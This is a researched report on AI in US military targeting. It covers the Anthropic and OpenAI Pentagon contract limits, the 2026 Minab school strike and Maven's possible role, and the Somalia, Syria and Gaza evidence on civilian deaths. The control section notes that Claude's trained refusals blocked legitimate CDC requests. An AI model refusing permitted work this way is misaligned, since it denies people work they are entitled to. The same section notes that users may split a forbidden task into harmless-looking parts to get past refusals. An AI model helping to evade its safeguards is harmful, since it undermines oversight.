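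Even if Anthropic won completely, the Pentagon would not have to accept a red line. Lin wrote that the department was free to choose its AI supplier, and Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that the government could choose not to buy Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The courts are deciding how much a refusal may cost a company. Anthropic feared that the original measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and a smaller company facing a loss on that scale might well give in.

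### How a use can be lawful and still cross a red line

US law largely permits an intelligence agency within the Pentagon to buy the messages and browsing histories of, say, ten million Americans from the companies that hold them. The main enforceable exception covers certain kinds of mobile-phone location data, according to *All Lawful Use* (2026), a guest post on the blog Astral Codex Ten by anonymous readers who are not lawyers but consulted an expert in national security law.

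Until recently, nobody could read so much material. An analyst could search for a dissident's name but would miss messages that didn't use it. With a language model, the agency could read all ten million people's messages, identify whom they refer to, and score each person's presumed loyalty. Anthropic would call this mass domestic surveillance. Under a contract for all lawful uses, the agency could do it without breaking the law or the contract.

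According to the same post, the government calls building a database "gathering" and uses "collecting" only for searching one. An official can therefore deny collecting data on millions of Americans even when the agency already holds it.

The rules on autonomous weapons are looser still. General laws on the use of force apply, but the specific rules are in a Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, which requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", and the government has called it a flexible term. A company that relies on the word "lawful" to keep its model out of such weapons is therefore relying on a policy that the Pentagon, its customer, can rewrite at any time.

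### What the other companies agreed to

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's announcement. OpenAI says the deal rules out essentially the same two uses as Anthropic's red lines. But the first clause of the wording it published lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and established safety protocols.

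OpenAI reconciles the two by saying that the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, including the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, so later changes would not loosen it. The expert consulted for *All Lawful Use* thought this a very unusual way to read a contract, because the main clause does not tie the law to any date. Even if OpenAI is right, freezing the law would not forbid the loyalty scores, which were lawful at the time of signing.

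OpenAI also argues that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons, because the models run only in the cloud and such weapons would need one on board. The critics reply that a model in a data centre could steer a drone remotely, as a human pilot does. They are right in principle, but the cloud-only rule would keep OpenAI's models out of weapons that must keep working after an enemy jams the radio link.

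OpenAI's remaining safeguard is its "safety stack", the technical protections around the model, which it says it fully controls. If OpenAI is allowed to use these protections to block some lawful uses, it can limit military use more than the law does. The critics could not tell whether it is allowed to, because the company had published too little. In an internal memo published by The Information, Amodei reportedly called the arrangement "safety theater", though he was writing about a rival that had just taken his company's place.

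The critics based their criticism in early March on excerpts of the signed agreement. A flat prohibition elsewhere in the agreement would answer much of it, but outsiders cannot check whether one exists because of the government's redactions.

Less is known about Google and xAI. Hegseth's January order covers their contracts too, and their classified agreements allow "lawful operational use". Hegseth told Anthropic in February that his other suppliers had never raised the concerns it had. Neither company is publicly known to have a contractual limit stricter than the law, although the unpublished text may contain one.

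### What each means of control can do

Contract terms let a company sue or leave if the customer breaks them, but the company has to find out first. Lin's order describes Anthropic's restrictions as a "purely contractual limit". The company could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. On a classified network, evidence of a breach would probably be secret. The terms still have some value because contracting officers and military lawyers are supposed to follow them, and staff who are uneasy about a request can cite them.

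Anthropic put its two restrictions in a usage policy, a list of things that customers agree not to do. On its commercial service, software can detect some harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. The Pentagon's version of the policy was more permissive, allowing offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. No software enforced that version, so in practice it was only a part of the contract.

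A developer can train a model to decline certain requests. Because these refusals are part of the model, they continue on a classified network even when nobody from the company is watching. They can restrict government users, but can easily block legitimate requests too. In 2025, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of their prompts, and Anthropic then worked with the government and its partners to fix this.

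They also depend on what the model can infer from the request. A request to rank vehicles by military importance may not show whether an officer will check the ranking or a drone will act on it. Users may also be able to split a forbidden task into parts that look harmless. The Pentagon tests each new model before approving it, so it can reject a model that refuses too much.

Training is still a developer's most durable influence over how its model is used, and the appeals court objected to that influence. Anthropic had said it had no back door or remote "kill switch". Judge Katsas answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI that remains "trapped in amber". The government's lawyers said they feared Anthropic might "surreptitiously alter" a model before delivering it. A developer that wants its model's refusals to enforce a red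 line would therefore do well to tell the customer exactly what the model will refuse, though under the majority's reading even that might not protect the developer.

A company's engineers on site at a military headquarters can see things that nobody at the company's own offices can. They might notice, for example, that officers were relying on a model for a task it does badly. OpenAI says its personnel will be "in the loop". But such engineers need security clearances, which forbid them to describe classified work to colleagues without clearance, and there is no public evidence that they can halt an operation. Maven has more than 100,000 users, and a few engineers could follow only a small part of what they do. The expert consulted for *All Lawful Use* doubted that the Pentagon would give such engineers a meaningful role in sensitive work.

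Monitoring is weaker on Claude Gov than on the commercial service. The monitoring software gives each prompt a risk score, but it cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts. If the Pentagon reads the scores, it can use them to police its own staff.

Withdrawing the service constrains an armed force only slowly. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The company can only stop supplying new models, which leaves the Pentagon with one that still works but gradually becomes outdated. This reassures commanders who worry about losing the software during a battle, and it undercuts Michael's claim that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. It also means that a company that discovers a terrible misuse cannot end it by itself.

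A government can also resist a company's attempt to withdraw. Trump threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help during the phase-out, and Hegseth had already raised the possibility of forcing it to supply Claude. But Anthropic did not try to leave. It had promised a smooth handover to another supplier, and the Pentagon ended the relationship.

### What the red lines leave out

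In June 2026 Bloomberg interviewed Amodei about the missile strike on the girls' school in Minab. He said that Anthropic did not know whether Claude had been used in connection with the strike, and that if it had, the use would not have crossed the company's red lines.

His ignorance fits the evidence in court. A company that cannot read the prompts cannot search them after a disaster, and has to rely on the armed force to tell it what happened. Asking questions can also create distrust. When the executive asked a contractor about the Venezuela raid, Michael cited the conversation as a reason to distrust the company. An armed force also has legitimate reasons to keep its operations secret from suppliers. But without reports of errors, a developer cannot easily find out whether its model contributed to one, or correct the fault in the next version.

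Amodei's remark about the red lines follows from their wording. Anthropic defines fully autonomous weapons as those that take humans out of the loop entirely. If a model puts a building on a target list and an officer approves the strike, a human is in the loop, even if the building is a school and the officer had only seconds to look. Such a mistake would not cross the red line, however many times it was repeated. OpenAI's ban on high-stakes automated decisions may have the same gap if a decision no longer counts as automated once a person has approved it.

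Anthropic's red line on surveillance is also limited, because it protects only Americans. The company supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence. US law permits mass surveillance of foreigners abroad, and the information collected can help find targets.

The red line against using today's models in fully autonomous weapons saves lives if the models would attack the wrong people more often than human operators do. But the main reported use of Claude in the Iran war was in decision support, which that line does not cover. A limit designed to reduce deaths in decision support would specify how staff verify a target, how much time they have, and whether the armed force must investigate its errors and tell the developer what it finds. No such requirement appears in the terms that the companies or the government have made public.

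## What part did AI play in the strike on the Minab school?

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war in Iran, US Tomahawk cruise missiles struck a primary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, about 120 of them children, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). It was the deadliest reported strike of the war (Frankel, *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, 2026). Within days, many people were blaming AI. The Pentagon has investigated the strike but has not published its findings, so most of what is publicly known about AI's part in it comes from unnamed officials.

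### How a school became a target

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school was in a building that had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026), a legal analysis of the strike, reports that between 2013 and 2016 the Iranians fenced the building off from the base, removed the watchtowers and opened three public entrances. They also painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated the walls in blue and pink. The Guard's navy still used other buildings on the same block, which were lawful targets.

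The Pentagon's official target database, run by the Defense Intelligence Agency, still listed the school as part of the base. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a software tool that wasn't linked to the database. The Los Angeles Times reported this, and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises its findings. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years late, and Congress's audit office warned of long-standing problems in 2020.

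The New York Times reported that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. That would date it to about 2019, several years after the fence and the sports field appeared. Old imagery cannot be the whole explanation, because anyone who looked at it closely should have seen signs of a school.

Central Command has built up a list of fixed targets over decades, and military lawyers review it. Former officials said in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) that the Minab compound was probably on the list. In the last day or two before a strike, reviewers normally look at each target again, and if something seems odd they can have computer-vision software compare old and new satellite images. Another step, called target vetting, is optional and checks the intelligence behind a target. One former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles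 Times it would be unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. It is not publicly known whether anyone vetted this target or asked for the image comparison.

Officers at Central Command created the coordinates from the outdated data, according to a preliminary US finding that the New York Times reported on 11 March and Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) relays. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that people involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg the Maven Smart System then included the site among those it recommended for attack on the first day. Bloomberg described Maven as informing a human decision and did not report that the software ordered the attack. David Petraeus, the retired general, has also said that, in his own assessment, a person made the final call. Nobody has said publicly who approved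 the target or how long that person spent on it.

### The missiles and the dead

A fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council reported in September that two missiles had hit the school a short time apart. The first struck the lower floor. The second struck the upper floor, where pupils had moved, "killing many of the children" (quoted in YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab*, 2026). Just Security counts three missiles and adds that after the first one, the principal was phoning parents and asking them to collect their children. It is not known whether the launch crews had programmed every missile in advance. If they had, nobody could have reconsidered after the first hit.

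The mission also concluded that "the building of the school was the intended point of impact". If so, someone mistakenly chose the building as a target, and the school was not hit by a stray missile or caught in a blast meant for the base.

Estimates of the dead range from about 156 to 175:

- The UN mission's figure is 156 or 157. YAC News gives at least 156, and EconoTimes gives 157, including 123 boys and girls. An Associated Press report in Naharnet's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) says that at least 178 civilians died in the two strikes the mission examined. The other strike, in Lamerd, killed 22, which leaves 156 for Minab.
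- Just Security gives at least 165 but does not name the source of its figure.
- Iranian state media said 168, most of them children. Iran's foreign ministry spokesperson, quoted by Middle East Eye, spoke of 168 "little angels", as if all the dead had been children. A UN communication in July also cited at least 168, as information received and not as a final count.
- Iranian authorities told the New York Times in March that at least 175 people had died.

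The mission's figure is probably the best. Its members also accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity, so they had no obvious reason to favour it. But they could not enter the country. Their report drew on 73 witnesses, satellite imagery, video and documents from the Iranian government, as the mission's chair told the council in UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026).

The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It considered the failure to update the intelligence worse than negligence, because the United States knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and recklessly went ahead. Before the mission reported, Just Security had argued that the known facts fell short of a war crime under the Rome Statute, which requires intent, but that the failure to verify the target was a violation in itself.

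The United States has not officially accepted responsibility for the strike. President Trump at first blamed Iran, and said in June that "nobody" had attacked a girls' school on purpose. Admiral Brad Cooper of Central Command testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

### Competing explanations

Albergotti's article, published by the news site Semafor on 18 March, blamed people. His sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, said that human analysts had overlooked changes in the satellite images, and had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. He wrote that the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets, and that Minab was a fixed site already on file. But much of this describes how targeting usually works, and his sources' account of what reviewers "would have" done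 is not evidence of what they did here.

The Los Angeles Times put more of the blame on the databases. At least two intelligence databases had never been connected to the official one, so a correct observation by one analyst could not reach the officers planning strikes. But Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the newspaper that there is no excuse for failing to check intelligence, and that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism.

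Bloomberg's September account gives AI a larger part. According to *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry described outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. Some Central Command staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and specialists in civilian harm had not assessed the site.

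All three accounts trace the strike to an incorrect record, but they differ mainly over what AI did with it. Bloomberg's account deserves the most weight on AI's role because its sources knew about the inquiry into this strike. However, those sources are anonymous, and "heavy reliance on AI" is a convenient finding for officers who would otherwise take all the blame. People who have built or promoted military AI have an incentive to play down its role.

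The UN mission wrote that the United States had acted on insufficiently verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026). This claim doesn't fit neatly with any of the accounts above. If it is right, the planners had another reason to strike, and the old database entry explains only part of what went wrong.

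### Did AI produce the error?

AI almost certainly did not cause the school's misclassification. The building became a school between 2013 and 2016, and its classification was out of date from then on, so the mistake is older than both Project Maven and Claude. Armed forces have made this kind of mistake without such software. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because it relied on an outdated map.

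AI could still have added a second error. For instance, a computer-vision model might have labelled a recent picture of the school as a barracks, which would have seemed to confirm the database. There is no published report that this happened, and US officials said in March that an AI tool was unlikely to be the origin of the mistake.

### Did AI pass the error on?

AI probably contributed to the strike, if Bloomberg's sources are right. Official records listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven recommended it as a target under that listing. Before Bloomberg's report, Just Security had warned that such a system might have "laundered" the old classification into the strike plan by making it look like the result of fresh analysis.

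Passing on an error matters only if the result would have been different without Maven. The compound was probably on Central Command's list already, and officers working from that list by hand could have copied the same wrong entry. But automation bias may have led staff to check a target Maven recommended less carefully than one they had found themselves, and Bloomberg's sources say some staff did trust the system too much. Maven may also have brought more sites into the first day's attack, and a shorter list might have left Minab out. Still, a naval base near the Strait of Hormuz would probably have ranked high on any list, and the school was on file as part of that base.

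### Did AI leave people too little time?

Bloomberg reported that Maven cut the time spent on lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes. If the same number of reviewers must check more targets, each target gets less attention. Five reviewers who each worked 12 hours a day for the two days before a war would have 72 minutes per target for 100 targets, but only about seven for 1,000. Seven minutes is long enough to look up a building on an online map, but not to obtain a new satellite image and ask an analyst about it. The actual number of reviewers is not public.

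Former officials said the AI systems had largely worked as programmed but that people may be unable to keep up with them (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Both warnings are general, and the only evidence tied to Minab is the inquiry's reported mention of compressed timelines.

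There is good reason to doubt that pace was the main cause. Minab was a fixed site, and the United States chose when to start the war. Analysts had at least six years after the 2019 note to correct the entry, and they reviewed the building more than once without doing so. But the final review is a separate safeguard, and a hurried reviewer is more likely to accept whatever is in the file, so pace may have removed the last chance to catch the mistake. Even then, commanders decided to hit 1,000 targets in a day, which the software made possible but did not require.

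### Which records would settle it?

The edit history of the database entry would show when the classification became wrong and whether any automated tool edited it. Maven's logs should show where its recommendation came from. If the system only retrieved the site from Central Command's list, it passed on a human error, but if a model assessed the building afresh and classified it as military, AI contributed an error of its own.

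To judge whether pace played a part, investigators would need to know who opened the target file, for how long, and which images they saw. Approval after 30 seconds would suggest haste or misplaced trust, while approval after an hour with the 2019 images would suggest poor data or poor judgement. Investigators could also compare the share of proposed targets that reviewers rejected on the first day with the share in slower weeks. A much lower share on the first day would suggest that checking had suffered, unless planners had prepared those targets with more care.

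The Pentagon should have most of these records. It opened an independent investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, but it delayed a related intelligence review, according to a CNN report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth when the findings would be published. Two days later Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that senior officials planned to withhold the findings until after the 3 November midterm elections. By 23 October the Pentagon had not announced a date.

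### What is known about Claude

Claude was part of Maven when the war began, where it summarised documents among other things, but its role in this strike is unknown. The Decoder says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. US forces struck about that many targets in total that day with Maven's help, so the figure may credit Claude with the whole system's work.

EconoTimes reports that Bloomberg's sources said Maven recommended the school, but did not say which part of Maven did so. A simple database query could have put the site on the list without any language model. Claude might also have summarised a file on the compound and repeated the old classification, or helped to rank the site against others. It could not have learned of the analyst's 2019 note unless someone had given it access to the tool that held the note. Anthropic has said it does not know whether Claude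 had any connection with the strike. Records of the prompts and answers about Minab, if the Pentagon kept them, would show whether it did.

### What Central Command changed

Central Command responded by tightening its procedures and using more AI. It worked with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office to make dozens of changes to the Maven system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Analysts also get more open-source information about civilian activity near a target, and staff must do more to review and update planned targets before a commander authorises a strike.

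Software of this kind could have caught the Minab error. A computer-vision model could have compared an image from before 2013 with a current one and marked the new fence, entrances and sports field. A language model could have searched the web for the school, which had been online for years. Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. If the Pentagon had connected its databases, a program could also have used the target's coordinates to match it to the analyst's note. Any of these checks should have led the system to hold the target until a person had resolved the discrepancy.

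Albergotti therefore had good reason to call this an error that AI would be unlikely to make. But US forces were using AI that day, and it did not prevent the strike. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the military uses these targeting systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. A system built to find targets will not check them unless someone also sets it up to do so and supplies the necessary data.

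Automatic checks would also make mistakes. On a hypothetical list of 1,000 targets, ten of which are really civilian, a checker that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would produce about 59 warnings. Staff could study 59 cases far more closely than 1,000, and nine civilian sites would probably survive. The tenth would be among the roughly 940 targets the software passed, which reviewers might now check less carefully than before.

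Maven still cannot correct the official database. If an analyst rejects a target but nobody changes the entry, the same building can appear again in the next plan. Some defence officials and outside experts still expect bad intelligence to cause deadly mistakes, and the Pentagon has not published figures on how many mistakes the new checks have caught.

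## Has AI used in attacks lowered or raised deaths so far?

The Minab school was one of more than 13,000 US targets in the Iran war, and a single disaster cannot show whether AI makes attacks more or less deadly overall. That requires comparing many attacks, and there is little evidence so far: one before-and-after study (from Somalia), some accuracy figures, a few deaths that journalists have linked to AI, and accounts from Gaza and Ukraine.

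### The case that AI spares lives

The roboticist Arkin argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, around 2010, that armed robots could one day treat civilians better than human soldiers do. He thought the robots only had to improve on soldiers' poor record, not be perfect.

Much of Arkin's argument is about fear. A soldier who cannot tell whether an approaching figure is armed may shoot first, because waiting could be fatal. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can wait until it is sure. It also feels no anger or desire for revenge. It can carry sensors that detect people through walls and combine information from many sources faster than a person can. People under stress tend to fit new information to what they already expect, which is called scenario fulfilment. Some researchers think this helped cause the USS Vincennes to shoot down an Iranian airliner in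 1988, and Arkin thinks robots need not have the same weakness. Soldiers might also behave better beside a robot that could report their crimes.

Arkin supported this with a 2006 survey of US soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated noncombatants, for example by kicking them or needlessly destroying their property. About 17% agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Only 55% of the soldiers and 40% of the marines said they would turn in a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person. Very angry troops were nearly twice as likely as calmer ones to mistreat noncombatants.

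This is a strong argument about infantry, but much of it does not apply to the software that armed forces now use most. An officer who picks targets at a headquarters is rarely in immediate danger, so fear for his own life explains few of his mistakes. Arkin's points about sensors, combining information and expectations do apply. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), from the US research organisation CNA, draws on a study of thousands of incidents to explain how US operations came to harm civilians. In one incident, a pilot linked a report of a threat to the wrong place and attacked civilians and friendly troops. Software might catch such a mistake by comparing the pilot's aim point with the reported position. According to CSIS, Maven already shows the positions of friendly forces and civilian populations on the same display as the targets.

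Better information can also allow less destructive methods. A commander who knows which room a fighter is in can use a small warhead and leave the rest of the building standing. If software can track the fighter's car for hours, the commander can wait to strike until it leaves the market. Sending a machine down a dangerous street instead of a patrol also keeps the patrol's soldiers from being killed there.

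Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said in March 2026 that America can now "target more precisely, more accurately, more quickly", 24/7 Wall St.'s *Palantir CEO* (2026) reports. His company sells the product, and he gave no figures for lives saved. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* reports that after the First World War enthusiasts for air power were already imagining less bloody wars, and that civilian casualties remain a constant risk even with today's precision weapons.

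### How the same tools could cost lives

People may defer to the machine, as some Central Command staff reportedly did before the Minab strike. Screens can also make killing feel less real. The Brennan Center, a US legal policy institute, warns that reliance on AI reduces people to "blips and data points" and could desensitise soldiers. Arkin similarly warned that drone crews can kill from the other side of the world and feel no regret, and used this to argue for robots that follow the law by themselves. His warning is more relevant than his proposed solution to decision-support software, because a person still makes the decision from a distance.

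A faulty model also makes the same error at every headquarters that uses it, whereas tired analysts each misread different images. Even a good model will mark many harmless objects if it searches widely enough. Suppose it examines 10,000 vehicles, 20 of which are missile launchers. It finds 18 of the launchers and wrongly marks 1% of the other vehicles, or about 100. It has classified 99% of the vehicles correctly, but about 85% of those it marked are harmless. Analysts have to remove these by hand, and searching twice as many vehicles would give them twice as many to remove.

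Finally, when finding and planning for a target takes minutes instead of hours, commanders can attack places they would once have left alone. Governments may also start wars more readily if their own soldiers face less danger. Arkin's *Military robotics and the robotics community's responsibility* lists a lower threshold for war among the counterarguments, along with the spread of robotic weapons and the gradual widening of their missions. In a later article, he wrote that if this technology cannot reduce harm to civilians, "then indeed it should be banned".

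### Somalia before and after Maven

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) comes closest to testing these arguments. The Intercept published the study in November with Airwars, a British group that records civilian deaths from military strikes. The US military introduced Maven's image-recognition software at Baledogle Airbase in Somalia in December 2017, according to Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven. The official who oversaw the software's integration told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than Iraq, Syria or Afghanistan, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the Airwars version of the article.

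Airwars has tracked alleged US strikes in Somalia since 2007, so its data made it possible to compare the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the counts. The ratios and deaths per strike are calculated from these counts.

| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
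| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes that killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | at least 1.4 times |

*Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria*, an entry in the Bureau of AI incident register, quotes the study's wording for the figure of 79, which it calls a minimum.

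Most of the rise in civilian deaths came from the increase in strikes from 64 to 153. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. If only the deaths per strike had risen, about eight more people would have died. The remaining 11 deaths came from the two increases combined, because the additional strikes were also deadlier.

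Both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike rose. With 2.4 times as many strikes, deaths per strike would have had to fall by 58%, from 0.39 to 0.16, to keep total deaths at 25.

The rise in deaths per strike is the weaker finding. About nine of the 64 strikes in the first period harmed civilians (one in seven), compared with about 31 of the 153 in the second (one in five). On these rough numbers, a strike that harmed civilians killed between two and three of them on average in both periods, so deaths per strike rose because a larger share of strikes harmed civilians. But with so few strikes, a gap this large between the two shares would appear by chance about one time in four even if the true risk had not changed.

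### What else changed in Somalia

In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which loosened the rules for strikes. Until then, US forces needed near certainty that the target was present and that they would not harm civilians. Brian Castner of Amnesty International told Democracy Now! that the change had made "a huge difference". Shabibi also writes that the administration let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and that private contractors took on a larger role.

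The strict rules applied for about 15 of the earlier period's 24 months, and the loose rules applied for the other nine and for all of the later period. Simply comparing the two periods therefore attributes to Maven some of the harm that the rule change caused. The rise in strikes also began too early for Maven to explain it, because Maven was not in Somalia for most of Trump's first year in office. Figures from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, now on the Airwars website, show at least 161 US strikes in Yemen and Somalia during that year, more than triple the year before.

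Later figures also suggest that policy drives the number of strikes. Barack Obama launched 48 airstrikes in Somalia in eight years and Joe Biden 51 in four, while Trump launched 63 in 2019 alone, according to Common Dreams. By the beginning of December 2026, that year's total had reached at least 104, according to DeCamp's *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026). Maven became more capable during Biden's presidency, but strikes in Somalia were far less frequent than under Trump. So more capable software does not necessarily lead to more frequent strikes, although it may make them easier for a government that wants them.

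A fairer comparison would begin in March 2017, so that the same rules applied before and after Maven. But it would include only nine months of strikes from before Maven, probably too few to settle the question.

A longer baseline reverses the result for deaths per strike, so the choice of baseline can make attacks look safer or more dangerous. Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths*, using Airwars figures, lists 67 US actions and at least 59 civilian deaths under George W. Bush and Obama, compared with 276 actions and at least 134 civilian deaths in Trump's first term. Civilian deaths per action fell 45%, from 0.88 to 0.49, while total civilian deaths more than doubled. These figures include ground operations and cover 11 months of Trump's term before Maven arrived, so they are no better as a test of the software.

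The death counts are uncertain too. In early 2020 US Africa Command, which runs US operations in Somalia, admitted killing only two civilians there in more than a decade, according to The Intercept (2020). They were a woman and a child who died near El Buur in April 2018. The Intercept later published the military's inquiry into their deaths (Pulitzer Center, 2023). Africa Command's internal documents listed seven reports from the first half of 2019 alone, which alleged that at least 18 civilians had been killed or injured. Garowe Online's *US airstrikes in Somalia killed up to 174 people in 2025* (2025) reports that New America, a US think tank, counts between 6 and 31 civilian deaths in Trump's first term. The lower figure is less than a twentieth of Airwars' minimum for the same four years.

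Much of the difference comes from how researchers decide which reports to believe and who carried out each strike. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives 91 to 167 civilian deaths from declared or likely US actions since 2007. Shabibi's two periods add up to at least 104 deaths in only four years, so that count probably includes less certain cases. According to an analysis in Hiiraan Online, broad criteria catch strikes that the United States has tried to attribute to others, but they can also lead researchers to blame the United States for other forces' attacks. If Somali reporting improved after 2017, recorded deaths would also rise faster than real ones.

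The study is good evidence that introducing Maven did not stop civilian deaths from rising sharply. It does not show that Maven caused the rise, and Shabibi does not claim it does. The article says that establishing AI's role across enough cases is "nigh impossible" because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

### How accurate is the software?

Maven's first models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and at times less than 10%, according to Manson's book. The Somalia article repeats these figures but does not apply them to Somalia, where the developers had thousands of hours of local drone footage for training. Snow, dense foliage and decoys reduce the software's accuracy, and in deserts it can still fall below 30%, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). An older, often-repeated comparison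 credits Maven with about 60% and human analysts with 84%, but it is weak evidence about the current version.

A single accuracy figure also doesn't show which mistakes the software makes. Overlooking a tank may get the army's own soldiers killed, while labeling a delivery van as a rocket launcher may get civilians killed. A model that missed 70% of the tanks but never mislabeled a van could be useless to the army and still harmless to civilians. The most important comparison is between analysts working with Maven and analysts working without it, because a person is supposed to check each label before an attack.

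Vice Admiral Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said in 2025 that Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If a cell of 20 people divided those decisions evenly, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. The Pentagon has published no error rate for the version it used in Iran, so outsiders cannot tell how often a person would need to catch an error in that time.

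### Deaths linked to Maven in Syria and Iraq

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving a farm labourer named Barakat home from work at an olive press. Maven detected their vehicle, which human observers had missed, according to Manson's book, which Shabibi cites. The ground commander called in an attack that killed both friends, and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

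If this account is right, Maven worked as designed and detected a real vehicle. It could not determine that the men inside had bought coffee and pumpkin seeds and were on their way home. Without Maven, nobody might have noticed them. The case therefore suggests how better detection could cause additional deaths, when a machine finds something that people would have overlooked and a commander in the middle of a dangerous raid treats it as a threat. The same alert could have saved the raiding party if the men had been fighters.

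Maven's role is less certain in the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student in Iraq. On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that Maven had helped identify targets. The US military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi and sent his family a letter of condolence. Airwars thinks this may be the first time a military has admitted killing a civilian in an AI-assisted strike.

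A Central Command spokesperson first told Airwars there was "no indication" that anyone had used AI in the targeting, then said there was "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those Moore had described. A US report in late 2024 found it "more likely than not" that the strikes killed two civilians, according to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, but the review released in 2025 admitted only one.

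Al-Rawi was standing a few metres from a parked car when the strike hit it. If the car was the right target, Maven did not misidentify it, and the mistake was attacking while someone was beside it. A check for bystanders might have saved him, but more accurate software would not necessarily have done so.

### Target lists in Gaza

Israel has used AI to produce targets in Gaza on a much larger scale than the United States did in Somalia. A system called the Gospel proposes targets so quickly that Israeli officers have compared it to a "mass assassination factory". Another system, Lavender, at one point listed 37,000 people as potential targets because of apparent links to Hamas. Airwars reports that an Israeli intelligence source said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". At that speed, one officer could approve all 37,000 names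 in about 26 eight-hour days.

The Israeli army says that such systems make attacks more precise. The Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* argues that the systems have accelerated civilian deaths, though it accepts that AI is not the only cause. It quotes Yuval Abraham, an Israeli investigative journalist, who thinks AI let Israel achieve the effects of carpet bombing while keeping the legitimacy of an assault guided by data.

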